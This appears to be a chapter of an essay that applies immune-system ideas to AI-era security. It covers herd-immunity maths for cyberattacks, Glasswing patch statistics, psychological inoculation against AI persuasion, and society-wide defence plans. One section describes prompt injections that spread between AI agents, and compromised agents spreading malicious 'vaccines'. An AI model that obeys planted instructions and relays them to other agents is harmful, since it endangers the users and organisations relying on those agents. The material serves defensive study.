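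The arithmetic holds only until the attack begins to run out of targets. If the network had just 50,000 vulnerable machines, the attack would have compromised most of them before the fix arrived. The three hours start at the first compromise, so if nobody notices the attack for two hours, only one hour is left to find, test and install the fix.

### How many systems need protection

A fix does not have to reach everyone to stop an outbreak. Epidemiologists use the basic reproduction number, R<sub>0</sub>, which is the average number of others that one infected individual would infect if nobody were protected. Suppose a share v of the population has a defence that blocks a fraction e of infections. Each case then causes, on average,

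R = R<sub>0</sub>(1 − ev)

new cases, and the outbreak shrinks if R is below 1. The share that needs protection is therefore

v > (1 − 1/R<sub>0</sub>) / e.

The herd-immunity threshold is the share of members that must be protected to stop an infection from spreading. It equals 1 − 1/R<sub>0</sub> divided by the defence's effectiveness. With R<sub>0</sub> = 5 and a defence that is 90 per cent effective, the threshold is 0.8/0.9, or about 89 per cent. Above that level, unprotected members are also fairly safe, because an infection usually dies out before it reaches them. If the defence were only 75 per cent effective, the threshold would be 107 per cent, which is impossible to reach. Each case would still cause 1.25 others even if every member were protected, so defenders would also have to reduce contact between systems.

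The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to infect everyone else and that protection is spread evenly, but neither is true of real networks. Some members, such as an IT supplier with remote access to hundreds of clients, have far more contacts than others. One unprotected supplier of this kind can cause a large outbreak even when average coverage looks sufficient. Protecting such suppliers first can therefore achieve more than protecting many ordinary firms.

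Protection also clusters. For example, 95 per cent of well-funded organisations might install a fix, but only 40 per cent of poorly funded ones. If the poorly funded group makes up a tenth of the total, overall coverage is 89.5 per cent, just above the threshold. But if its members deal mostly with one another, R within the group is 5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.4) = 3.2, and the attack spreads rapidly among them.

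Herd immunity also requires the attack to spread from victim to victim. A criminal who scans the internet for a known flaw attacks each target directly, so a firm gains no protection from its neighbours' patches. The firm may even attract more attention once easier targets are gone.

### Harmful instructions that spread between AI agents

Some prompt injections spread from victim to victim because an agent that obeys the planted instructions also sends them to other agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) models this spread with the formula R = k × p, where k is the number of agents that read each message and p is the chance that a reader obeys the instructions and passes them on.

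On a forum that every agent reads, k, the number of other agents that an agent's messages reach, is the total number of agents minus one. Making each agent ten times harder to fool gains nothing if its messages reach ten times as many readers. The paper recommends defences that cover the whole channel. Agents can treat messages from other agents as information rather than commands, messages can carry a record of where their content came from, and the channel can limit how many agents one message reaches.

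*AgentWorm* (2026) assumes that every agent has five contacts, and projects an R<sub>0</sub> of 2.0 for the most resistant model it tested and 4.2 for a highly compliant one. If a defence is 90 per cent effective, about 56 and 85 per cent of agents, respectively, would need it to stop an outbreak from growing. However, the assumption of equal contacts is doubtful. In the experiments in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), each agent infected early on infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, but a few agents did most of the spreading. The samples were small, with 19 to 30 early infections per model, and in one case a single agent infected 19 others. If real deployments are similarly uneven, defenders should start with the agents whose output is read by the most others.

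A cure can also spread from agent to agent. In *Cowpox* (2025), a few defender agents detect abnormal output and produce a harmless item that displaces the infectious one. Other agents pass the item on in their normal conversations, and it protects them until they delete it from memory. IBM's researchers had considered a similar idea, fighting self-replication with self-replication, before settling on a central laboratory.

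This method is fast and needs no central server, but *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) argues that cured agents keep retrieving the same cure instead of returning to their varied normal behaviour. Shen and colleagues also warn that compromised agents could distribute malicious "vaccines". An agent should therefore at least verify who issued a cure before accepting it. IBM planned to use digital signatures for the same reason.

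Organisations also need ways to warn each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a compromise can arrive through another organisation's agent, along a path that the receiving organisation cannot see or control. A company might clean its own agents repeatedly while a supplier's agent keeps reinfecting them.

### From a discovered flaw to an installed patch

Software patching is the most developed system for distributing protection. Someone finds a flaw and reports it privately to the people who maintain the software. They check the report, write a fix and release it for users to install. Unlike an antibody, a patch can protect people before anyone has been attacked.

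AI has made the first step much faster than the others. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model so that they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself, meaning software whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for that work:

| Stage | Total by 2 November 2026 |
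|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

About one reported flaw in eight has a fix. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports 217 fixes, far fewer than Anthropic's total, based on an analysis by the security firm VulnCheck. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Anthropic's total seems the better measure of repairs, and Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells its own vulnerability data.

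The gap is growing even by Anthropic's count. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) recorded 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws. The share with a fix has since doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without one has tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,460. Part of that backlog is new, and some of the flaws in it aren't real, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check.

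#### Checking takes longer than finding

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. His slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), describe AI reports as easy to generate, hard to process and rarely accompanied by fixes. Each report takes hours or days to assess, though a confirmed flaw is usually quick to fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined 34 Glasswing reports on curl. The curl project had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated six as low in severity, and nine were still pending.

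That is much worse than Anthropic's figure of 94 per cent confirmed by outside firms, but the two measure different things. The firms' figure includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't consider worth fixing. A maintainer also knows how people use the software, which often determines whether a bug is dangerous.

Finders can do more of the checking themselves. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. That saves maintainers' time, but someone still has to pay for the checking.

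AI could also write the patches, but not yet reliably without supervision. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without breaking something else. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Six difficult cases are weak evidence about routine repairs, and newer models may do better. IBM's system had an easier problem because it could test a virus signature on thousands of known programs, while a patch has to preserve everything users rely on.

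#### A released fix protects nobody until someone installs it

Even a finished fix can be slow to reach users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses "backport gaps", where maintainers have repaired the main copy of the code but not the released versions that people use. Organisations are also slow to install patches after release. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting and 107 days for others. The data dates from February 2026, so organisations may have become faster since.

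Attackers can be much quicker. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, cites figures from the security firm Rapid7 showing an average of three days from disclosure to exploitation for 43 serious flaws that attackers began to exploit in the third quarter of 2026. But Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, found that this interval had a median of 272 days for 1,656 flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, and was more than a year for almost half of them.

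These results conflict less than they appear to. Rapid7 looked at newly exploited, serious flaws in a single quarter. The government catalogue dates only from 2021 and includes many older flaws, which makes Heaton's gaps longer. Together, the results suggest that defenders should install a few patches within days and also install older ones they missed.

Attackers use only a small share of known flaws. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for 2 of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) likewise reports that real attacks concentrate on a small subset, and recommends setting priorities by how likely a flaw is to be exploited, how exposed the system is and how far the damage could spread. The size of the backlog is therefore a poor measure of danger. However, most flaws that maintainers haven't fixed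 are still secret, and attackers may use more of them once they find them.

### Who stays exposed

Even a free patch takes work to install. Someone has to know that the organisation runs the affected software, test the patch and perhaps switch off a system while installing it. A bank has staff for this, but a village clinic may rely on a contractor who visits once a month, and its scanner may run on software that the manufacturer no longer updates. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that many of the projects upstream also lack reliable funding, while AI adds to their work.

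Small organisations used to have some protection because they were unprofitable to attack. Moody's, the credit-rating agency behind the figures on patching times, expects AI to weaken this protection by making attacks cheaper. It also considers companies with large networks particularly exposed, because they have more systems to look after. This change is still mostly a forecast. Rapid7 found that only 8 per cent of the threat reports it tracked involved operational use of AI, with humans still choosing the targets.

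Automatic updates are most helpful to organisations with the fewest staff. Bussa made this point about the Digital Immune System, which could run unattended in a small company, while larger customers wanted an administrator to approve each step. Protection can spread even more easily with hosted AI models, because the developer can change a safeguard once and protect every user the same day, but this doesn't work for models that people have downloaded. Automatic distribution also sends a faulty update to everyone, so developers should release updates in stages.

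When nobody can patch a device, something outside it has to protect it. The clinic's internet provider could block a known attack before it reaches the scanner, or the contractor could put the scanner on a separate network. Public money may do more good paying for this kind of protection than for finding more flaws.

### What secrecy and liability do to sharing

Unlike a measles vaccine, a software patch gives attackers useful information, because they can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong. Publishing a fix therefore protects those who install it quickly and increases the danger for those who don't.

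Maintainers traditionally manage this with an embargo, a period in which they prepare the fix in private. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that embargoes are losing their value because AI agents can turn small public clues into a working attack. He calls for faster patches and releases. The roughly 1,650 duplicates among Glasswing's findings support his argument, since attackers can probably also find a flaw that several defenders found independently. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because so many reports were arriving.

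Anthropic withholds details of serious flaws until most users have the patches. Schneier (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that outsiders then have to take the company's word for what it found. Anthropic partly addresses this objection with a ledger, where it publishes a hash for each finding, a string of characters computed from the details. When Anthropic later reveals the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the details haven't changed. This proves that Anthropic wrote the finding down earlier, but not that the flaw is real or serious.

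Companies also share threat intelligence, such as the addresses, files and methods that attackers use, often through a centre for their industry. Addresses are easy to share automatically, but attackers can easily change them. Descriptions of methods stay useful for longer, as they did for AgentAntibody, but they may reveal more about the victim. IBM's customers wanted to inspect virus samples before sending them, in case an infected document contained business secrets.

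A victim who reports an attack may give evidence to customers who want to sue, so its lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible. The US Congress tried to reduce this fear in 2015 with a law that shields companies from some lawsuits over sharing threat data. Such a shield should cover sharing but leave the company responsible for any carelessness that allowed the attack, or it would reward neglect. Distributing cures also carries legal risks. By 1997, at least one software company had sued an antivirus vendor whose product had wrongly identified the company's program as a virus.

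Making maintainers liable for unfixed flaws would give them a reason to work faster, but many are volunteers, who could quit. It would be fairer to place the duty on companies that sell products built on free software, since they can pay for repairs.

AI incident reporting is less developed than patching. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities, but a report that only the authorities see doesn't protect the next victim. An AI incident also may not have a fix that others can install, but other companies can still learn from a report that explains how the attack worked, even if they run a different model.

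Other companies could check their own systems against Hugging Face's timeline of the July intrusion, but only OpenAI knew what its agents had been doing in the weeks before. A scheme that takes reports only from victims will miss the warnings that a developer sees first.

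## Inoculating people against AI-generated persuasion

When someone uses AI to mislead people, the targets have to notice it themselves, because persuasion has no equivalent of a software patch, which protects a computer even if its owner doesn't understand the attack. Psychologists have tried to prepare people with a method modelled on vaccination.

The American social psychologist William McGuire proposed inoculation theory in 1961. He argued that people can build resistance to an argument by first meeting a weak version of it, much as a body builds resistance to a microbe. The treatment starts by warning people that someone may try to change their minds, which should motivate them to defend their view. They then see a weakened form of the argument and either read a refutation or work one out themselves, so that they have an answer ready.

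Suppose a health agency expects a rumour that a new vaccine causes infertility. It could warn parents that they may soon see a chart of falling birth rates, show them a crude version, and ask what else might explain the fall. A parent who has noticed that births were falling before the vaccine arrived will probably find the rumour's chart less convincing.

### Claims, techniques and corrections

The agency in this example inoculates people against one claim. It could instead teach them to be wary of any chart that presents two simultaneous changes as cause and effect. That would inoculate them against a technique, and it should also help with rumours nobody has predicted. This matters because AI can produce new claims faster than anyone can refute them.

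Inoculating people against a particular claim is like giving them an antibody, while inoculating them against a persuasion technique is like giving them an innate receptor. Innate receptors recognise patterns that the body's own cells lack, but honest speakers also use emotional language and oversimplify, so these techniques are a weaker sign of deception than those patterns are of infection.

Inoculation may also protect people against arguments it doesn't cover. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes using the method to teach people about AI. It cites a 2010 meta-analysis which found that inoculated people resisted counterarguments the treatment had not mentioned.

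Psychologists call inoculation and similar methods "prebunking", to distinguish them from debunking, which corrects a false claim after people have heard it. A correction can address the exact claim, but it may not reach everyone who heard it, and some people keep relying on a claim after learning it is false. Experiments have given conflicting results about which approach works better, as Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) note in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*.

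### The video experiments

*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested five videos, each about 90 seconds long. Each video warned viewers about a manipulation technique, explained it and gave a harmless, humorous example. In six randomised experiments with 6,464 Americans, some participants watched one of these videos and the others watched a video about freezer burn. Everyone then rated ten invented social media posts, each shown in either a manipulative or a neutral version.

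The table gives the results of the first five experiments as Cohen's d, the difference between the treated and control groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If d is 0.5, a random person from the treated group has about a 64 per cent chance of outscoring a random person from the control group, and if d is 0.2, the chance is about 56 per cent.

| Video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Choosing what to share |
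|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The videos mainly taught people to recognise the technique. They had much less effect on what people said they would share, which matters more to everyone else.

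The team then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched at least 30 seconds. Within a day, some viewers and a control group answered a single question about which technique a headline used, giving 22,632 answers in total. Viewers identified the technique correctly about 5 percentage points more often than the control group. The effect size was 0.09, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. At five cents a view, the campaign cost roughly a dollar for each extra person who could identify the technique a day later.

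*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect from a later field test, which showed British Instagram users a 19-second video about fearmongering. In a poll afterwards, 60 per cent of those who had watched at least half of the video identified the manipulation in a headline, compared with 38 per cent of a control group. The gap was about the same five months later, though the respondents were probably different people.

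This result is less impressive than it looks. Fewer than 1 per cent of the people who saw the first poll answered it, and the treated group contained only people who had chosen to keep watching. The poll also offered only two answers, "fearmongering" and "false dilemma". The right one was the subject of the video, so viewers could choose it just by remembering the video. The control group did worse than chance, which suggests the question was confusing.

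### How quickly protection fades

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments, with 11,759 participants in total, that followed people for about a month. One experiment used a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans cause global warming. People who read it without an inoculation message lowered their estimate of scientific agreement from 84 to 80 per cent, while those who read the message first raised theirs from 85 to 92 per cent.

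The researchers also tested a short video on emotional language and *Bad News*, an online game in which players learn six common misinformation techniques by spreading misinformation themselves. Some participants received a booster after eight or nine days. The effect sizes below come from different measures, so changes along each row are more informative than comparisons between rows.

| Treatment | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
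|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about the climate claim | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video on emotional language | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

How much people remembered of the treatment best predicted how long it worked. The most effective video booster explained again how to spot emotional language. A booster that only repeated the warning did not make people more motivated to resist, and protected them little better than no booster.

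A vaccinated person's memory cells persist without any effort, but people forget what they learn from a video. Maertens and colleagues caution that psychological inoculation generally protects less well than a medical vaccine and wears off sooner. A public campaign would therefore have to repeat its lessons, perhaps every few weeks.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

The YouTube and Instagram tests used only manipulative headlines, so people could do better on them either by judging more accurately or by becoming suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory separates the two. Discrimination is the ability to tell true items from false ones. Response bias is the general tendency to call items true or false, regardless of their accuracy.

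Suppose a reader judges 100 true and 100 false news items:

| Reader | True items believed | False items believed | Discrimination (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0 |
| After becoming more suspicious | 50 | 16 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| After becoming more discerning | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 |

The last two columns come from standard formulas, which Pfänder and Altay (2025) set out in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*. If H is the share of true items that the reader believes and F the share of false ones, then

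d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A positive c means that the reader leans towards calling things false.

The suspicious and discerning readers both reject 84 of the 100 false items, so they would score the same on a test with only false items. Their results would differ greatly in daily life, because most news is true. If 50 of every 1,000 items were false, the suspicious reader would believe about 8 fewer false items than before training but, in a form of autoimmunity, would reject about 180 more true ones.

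Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used this approach to reanalyse five earlier papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar game about COVID-19. They measured discrimination on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one experiment with 96 players, discrimination rose from 0.73 to 0.75, which could easily be chance. Response bias, on a scale from −1 to +1, rose from 0.07 to 0.24, so players had mainly become more willing to call things unreliable. Most of the other results were similar.

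The largest study, with 13,564 players, did show better discrimination between true and false headlines, from 0.88 to 0.91. However, the false headlines were invented, and Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out in *Re-examining the bad news game* (2025) that the true ones were about widely reported events, so players already rated them as highly reliable.

Seabrooke and colleagues also re-examined an Indian study that had found a clear improvement. All its participants saw one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, so the second set might have been easier. The team tested 150 Indian participants, swapping the sets for about half of them, and found no significant change in discrimination or response bias. The sample was much smaller than the original 1,002, but large enough to detect an effect of the size first reported.

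This criticism applies less to the laboratory studies of videos, because they included neutral posts and scored the difference between the two kinds of post. Difference scores can still mislead. In the example above, the gap between true and false items believed falls from 38 to 34 when the reader becomes suspicious, although the reader's ability to tell them apart stays the same.

### The defenders' reply and the rival meta-analyses

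Inoculation researchers responded with a larger analysis using the same theory. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025) argues that the extra suspicion may instead come from the design of the experiments, for example when a test contains more false items than true ones.

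*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* analyses 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and reaches the opposite conclusion. Inoculation did not improve people's ability to tell true information from false, and it made them more likely to call information false. Financial incentives improved this ability without making people more suspicious, so some mistakes may come from a lack of effort rather than skill.

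A third meta-analysis, *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, covers 40 studies and 85,373 participants. It found that inoculation reduced how credible people found misleading content (d = 0.35) and how willing they were to share it (d = 0.23). Since it measured responses only to misleading content, it can't settle the dispute.

In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford says that Simchon and colleagues' result made him more confident in inoculation, but notes that all 33 experiments behind it came from the proponents' research group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as unrealistic test items, combining them won't remove it. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023) reports that, in separate data, players became more suspicious but hardly better at telling true news from false.

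The choice of test items could explain much of the disagreement. Someone who has learned to spot emotional language should be good at separating posts that researchers wrote to be emotional from posts they wrote to be neutral. That skill is less useful for real news, where true reports may use emotional language and false ones may not.

Most people may also gain less from extra suspicion than campaigners assume. Pfänder and Altay's review of 67 papers found that people rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of 303 comparisons. In 203 of the 303, people made slightly larger errors about true news than about false news, so they were more often too sceptical than too gullible.

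There is good evidence that a short video can teach people to recognise a technique. It is still unclear whether this helps them tell true news from false, and the independent tests of *Bad News* are mostly discouraging. Until researchers settle the question, anyone running an inoculation campaign should test it on true items as well as false ones.

### From a fixed message to a conversation

A video or headline is the same for everyone, but a chatbot can respond to each person's doubts. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. The results show that chatbots can persuade people that such theories are true, and other experiments show that they can also talk people out of believing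 them.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on protection. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with an AI model instructed to change their views. One experiment used GPT-4.1 to discuss housing policy, and the other used Grok 4.5 to discuss one of 15 topics. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that developers or users can prompt such models to persuade, and that the models may present only one side of an issue.

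People who received no warning moved an average of 8.4 points towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale. The warning reduced this movement by 48 per cent, with a margin of error from 37 to 60 per cent. The reduction was 1.8 points in the housing experiment and just over 3 points in the other. The 8.4 points may overstate how much the AI persuaded people, because it usually argued against their starting position and extreme answers tend to move towards the middle anyway. The comparison between the warned and unwarned groups is still sound, because the researchers assigned people at random.

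Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would argue for, but this gave no significant extra protection. A label saying only that a message comes from an AI would probably protect people less than the general warning did. The unwarned participants presumably knew they were talking to an AI, since they had just answered questions about their trust in AI, and they still changed their views.

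The warning didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, which is encouraging. But the dispute over response bias applies here too. Every AI in these experiments tried to push people in a chosen direction and none gave balanced information, so the results can't show whether the warning made people better at resisting one-sided arguments or just harder to persuade. If it only made them harder to persuade, it would also make useful conversations less effective, such as those that correct false beliefs. Orchinik and Rand say future research should look at this.

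The warning is also only the first half of McGuire's treatment, because participants didn't practise refuting anything. This half will probably carry over to a conversation better than the other, because a warning about motive remains relevant whatever the chatbot says, whereas a rehearsed answer may fail if the chatbot has a good reply or changes its argument. A chatbot can also mislead people with carefully selected true facts, without using any of the five techniques in the videos. Practising against a persuasive chatbot might prepare people better than watching a video, but that needs a separate experiment.

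Another limitation is that participants read the warning just before the conversation, so the experiments didn't test whether it still worked days later. An honest AI company could repeat the warning at the start of every conversation, but a propagandist who runs a chatbot has no reason to. In that case, the warning would have to come from a school, a browser or the platform where the conversation takes place.

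Some researchers would put the defence inside the conversation, so that people don't have to remember a lesson. *LLM Wardens* (2026) studies a separate AI model that watches the exchange on the user's behalf, and *AI Watchdog* (2026) studies interfaces that detect manipulation. Such a monitor would still need to tell manipulation from forceful but honest argument. If it flagged both, users would learn to ignore it or come to distrust honest arguments too.

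### Has anyone measured herd immunity?

Herd immunity to misinformation would require inoculated people to pass on less of it, and the evidence that they do is mixed.

In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested the emotional-language video in a simulated feed. In four experiments, 3,832 people watched either that video or a control video partway through scrolling. The emotional-language video reduced sharing of emotionally manipulative posts only when the feed consisted entirely of invented posts from earlier research on that technique, and the effect was small (d = 0.16). It had no reliable effect on sharing when the feed contained real posts or invented posts that used other techniques as well. People who can identify manipulation when a researcher asks about it may not look for it while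 scrolling.

By contrast, *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023) found that inoculation reduced engagement with real misinformation in a simulation with 2,430 people in Britain. The studies measured different things, since McPhedran and colleagues used posts containing misinformation, while Wang and colleagues used emotional posts that they did not claim were false.

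Neither study measured herd immunity, nor did the YouTube or Instagram campaigns. Van der Linden and colleagues list effects on people's social networks as a subject for future research. Researchers can model herd immunity by assuming how much inoculation reduces sharing, but the result depends on that assumption. For example, if each person who shares a rumour leads 1.5 others to share it, an inoculation that cuts everyone's sharing by a tenth would reduce that number only to 1.35, and the rumour would keep growing.

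Researchers could measure herd immunity by inoculating different shares of the population in many separate communities, then checking whether people who were not inoculated encountered and believed less misinformation. Even if herd immunity did occur, it would give little protection against a chatbot that contacts each person directly.

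## Proposals for an immune system at the scale of society

The defences described so far protect particular companies, networks or people. Several authors have proposed an always-on, mostly automatic defence for a whole society. The earliest proposal was about tiny machines.

In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler, in *Engines of Creation*, predicted that people would learn to build machines out of individual molecules, and that some of these machines might copy themselves and spread out of control. He proposed an automated defence, an "active shield" of tiny machines that would patrol like white blood cells and destroy dangerous replicators. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* credits the book with the first discussion of safeguards for such technology. Drexler saw that a shield would have to cope with threats designed by intelligent opponents, so its builders would need to run both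 sides of an arms race in the laboratory.

Nobody has built an active shield or the replicators it was meant to fight. The idea shares a difficulty with later proposals. Somebody must decide in advance which replicators are dangerous, and machines that nobody can supervise individually then enforce that decision.

### Three plans for dividing the work

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, wants to spread the defence among as many people as possible. His programme, d/acc (decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), aims to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, as long as they don't also concentrate power. He introduced it in a 2023 essay and developed it in *d/acc* (2025), which imagines a pandemic in 2042. People carry pocket air testers, and a software update lets these detect the new virus a day after scientists identify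 its sequence. If the tester beeps, people put on a mask, and if they test positive, they stay at home. About 60 per cent of people do this, and air filters are already common, so the virus dies out within two months.

Who would pay is less clear, because open-source vaccines and free security software benefit everyone but earn little. Buterin has worked on quadratic funding, which tops up donations so that a project's total is proportional to the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A hundred donations of $1 then bring a project 100 times as much as one donation of $100. He admits that this can become a popularity contest in which projects that few people see get nothing, and many security software projects are like that.

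He would also use legal liability, for example by making the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks liable for the harm it then does. That would give everyone a reason to secure their systems, but it would be hard on an organisation like the village clinic mentioned earlier, which can't patch its own scanner.

*To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) proposes that government do much more. Nouri wants the United States to build a "digital immune system" of AI models that learn what normal activity looks like and act on departures from it. A model in an electricity substation could detect unusual voltages before equipment fails, and one in a DNA-synthesis laboratory could halt an order that contains a toxin gene. Nouri also wants models to catch disinformation before it spreads. Like the anomaly detectors described earlier, these models would probably work better on substations and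 DNA orders than on public debate.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) propose a defence with a similar function, without comparing it to an immune system. They argue that restrictions on AI models will work less well as more people become able to train them, so society should also reduce the harm from abilities that have already spread, much as flood defences reduce the harm from a changing climate. They describe a cycle of three steps: assess the risks, choose responses, then carry them out and measure whether they work.

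The responses can come at three points. Suppose AI makes it easy to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The company can avoid some attacks by making staff contact details harder to find. It can defend against the rest by training staff and flagging suspicious emails. If a thief still gets in, decoy documents or insurance can limit the damage. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi's shorter account, compares this to road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles grew, thanks to measures such as seat belts, speed limits and campaigns against drink-driving.

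| Plan | Who detects | Who responds | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d/acc* | People and communities with their own open-source tools | Mostly the same people, by choice | Donors, public-goods funds and whoever the law holds liable |
| Nouri | AI models inside power grids, laboratories and online platforms | The same models, within moments | Mainly the US government, which would also help small utilities, schools and local authorities |
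| Bernardi and colleagues | Auditors, researchers, AI companies and incident-reporting schemes | Whoever controls the relevant step, such as an email provider or a court | Governments, philanthropists and companies |

### What exists so far

Parts of these plans exist, though they were mostly developed for other reasons. Three days after Nouri's article appeared, DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, announced the winner of a two-year contest to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems are available as open source. DARPA's *Bio-Attribution Challenge yields tools to define biothreat origins at speed, scale* (2026) reports $180,000 in prizes for software that helps trace where a biological threat came from. That is close to what Nouri wanted, but DARPA doesn't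 connect the two.

Free tools for small organisations are also appearing. The SANS Institute ran a contest for AI incident responders that drew 123 entries, and put the best five into a free toolkit that defenders already download about 60,000 times a year. These tools may not be enough, because users have to supply an AI model, and hosted models may refuse to read attack logs, as Hugging Face discovered.

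In September 2026, Nvidia announced an open-source platform that can monitor AI agents and potentially quarantine them. Bomey and Sabin (2026) report in *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* that more than 100 other companies took part, and that some security teams are already overwhelmed by the choice of products.

Buterin reported in 2025 that open-source vaccines and several other projects were making progress, but that the leading projects in most of his areas were still proprietary.

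The largest sum comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation is finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". The programme covers engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. In biology, the foundation favours measures that work against any pathogen, such as cleaner indoor air and protective equipment, an approach closer to innate immunity than to a vaccine programme. In cybersecurity, it expects to concentrate on important organisations that can't afford the best defences.

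This is close to what Bernardi and colleagues asked for, and it puts some of the cost on an organisation tied to a company that creates the risk. But the same organisation chooses which risks receive money, so a grant recipient that studies the dangers of OpenAI's own products would be in an awkward position.

### ALIGN's AI Immune System

The most detailed design for an automatic defence is the AI Immune System, from Japan's AI Alignment Network (ALIGN). It is the main technical project of the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, which ALIGN set up on 1 January 2026 to pursue an idea from the AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa. His June 2025 manifesto called for humans and AIs to live together and protect each other's well-being.

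AI systems would constantly monitor one another and would isolate or stop any that behaved dangerously. They would also act against people who use AI to cause a catastrophe. The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *AI Immune System (AIS)* sets out four layers:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1. Edge Sensors | Watch agents' activity logs and use of resources, and pass on anything unusual |
| 2. Local Guardians | Combine these signals, and slow or isolate a suspect program at once |
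| 3. Regional Hubs | Vote on threats that need a wider view, in one to three seconds |
| 4. Global Nervous Net | Combines threat patterns from all regions and updates the rules |

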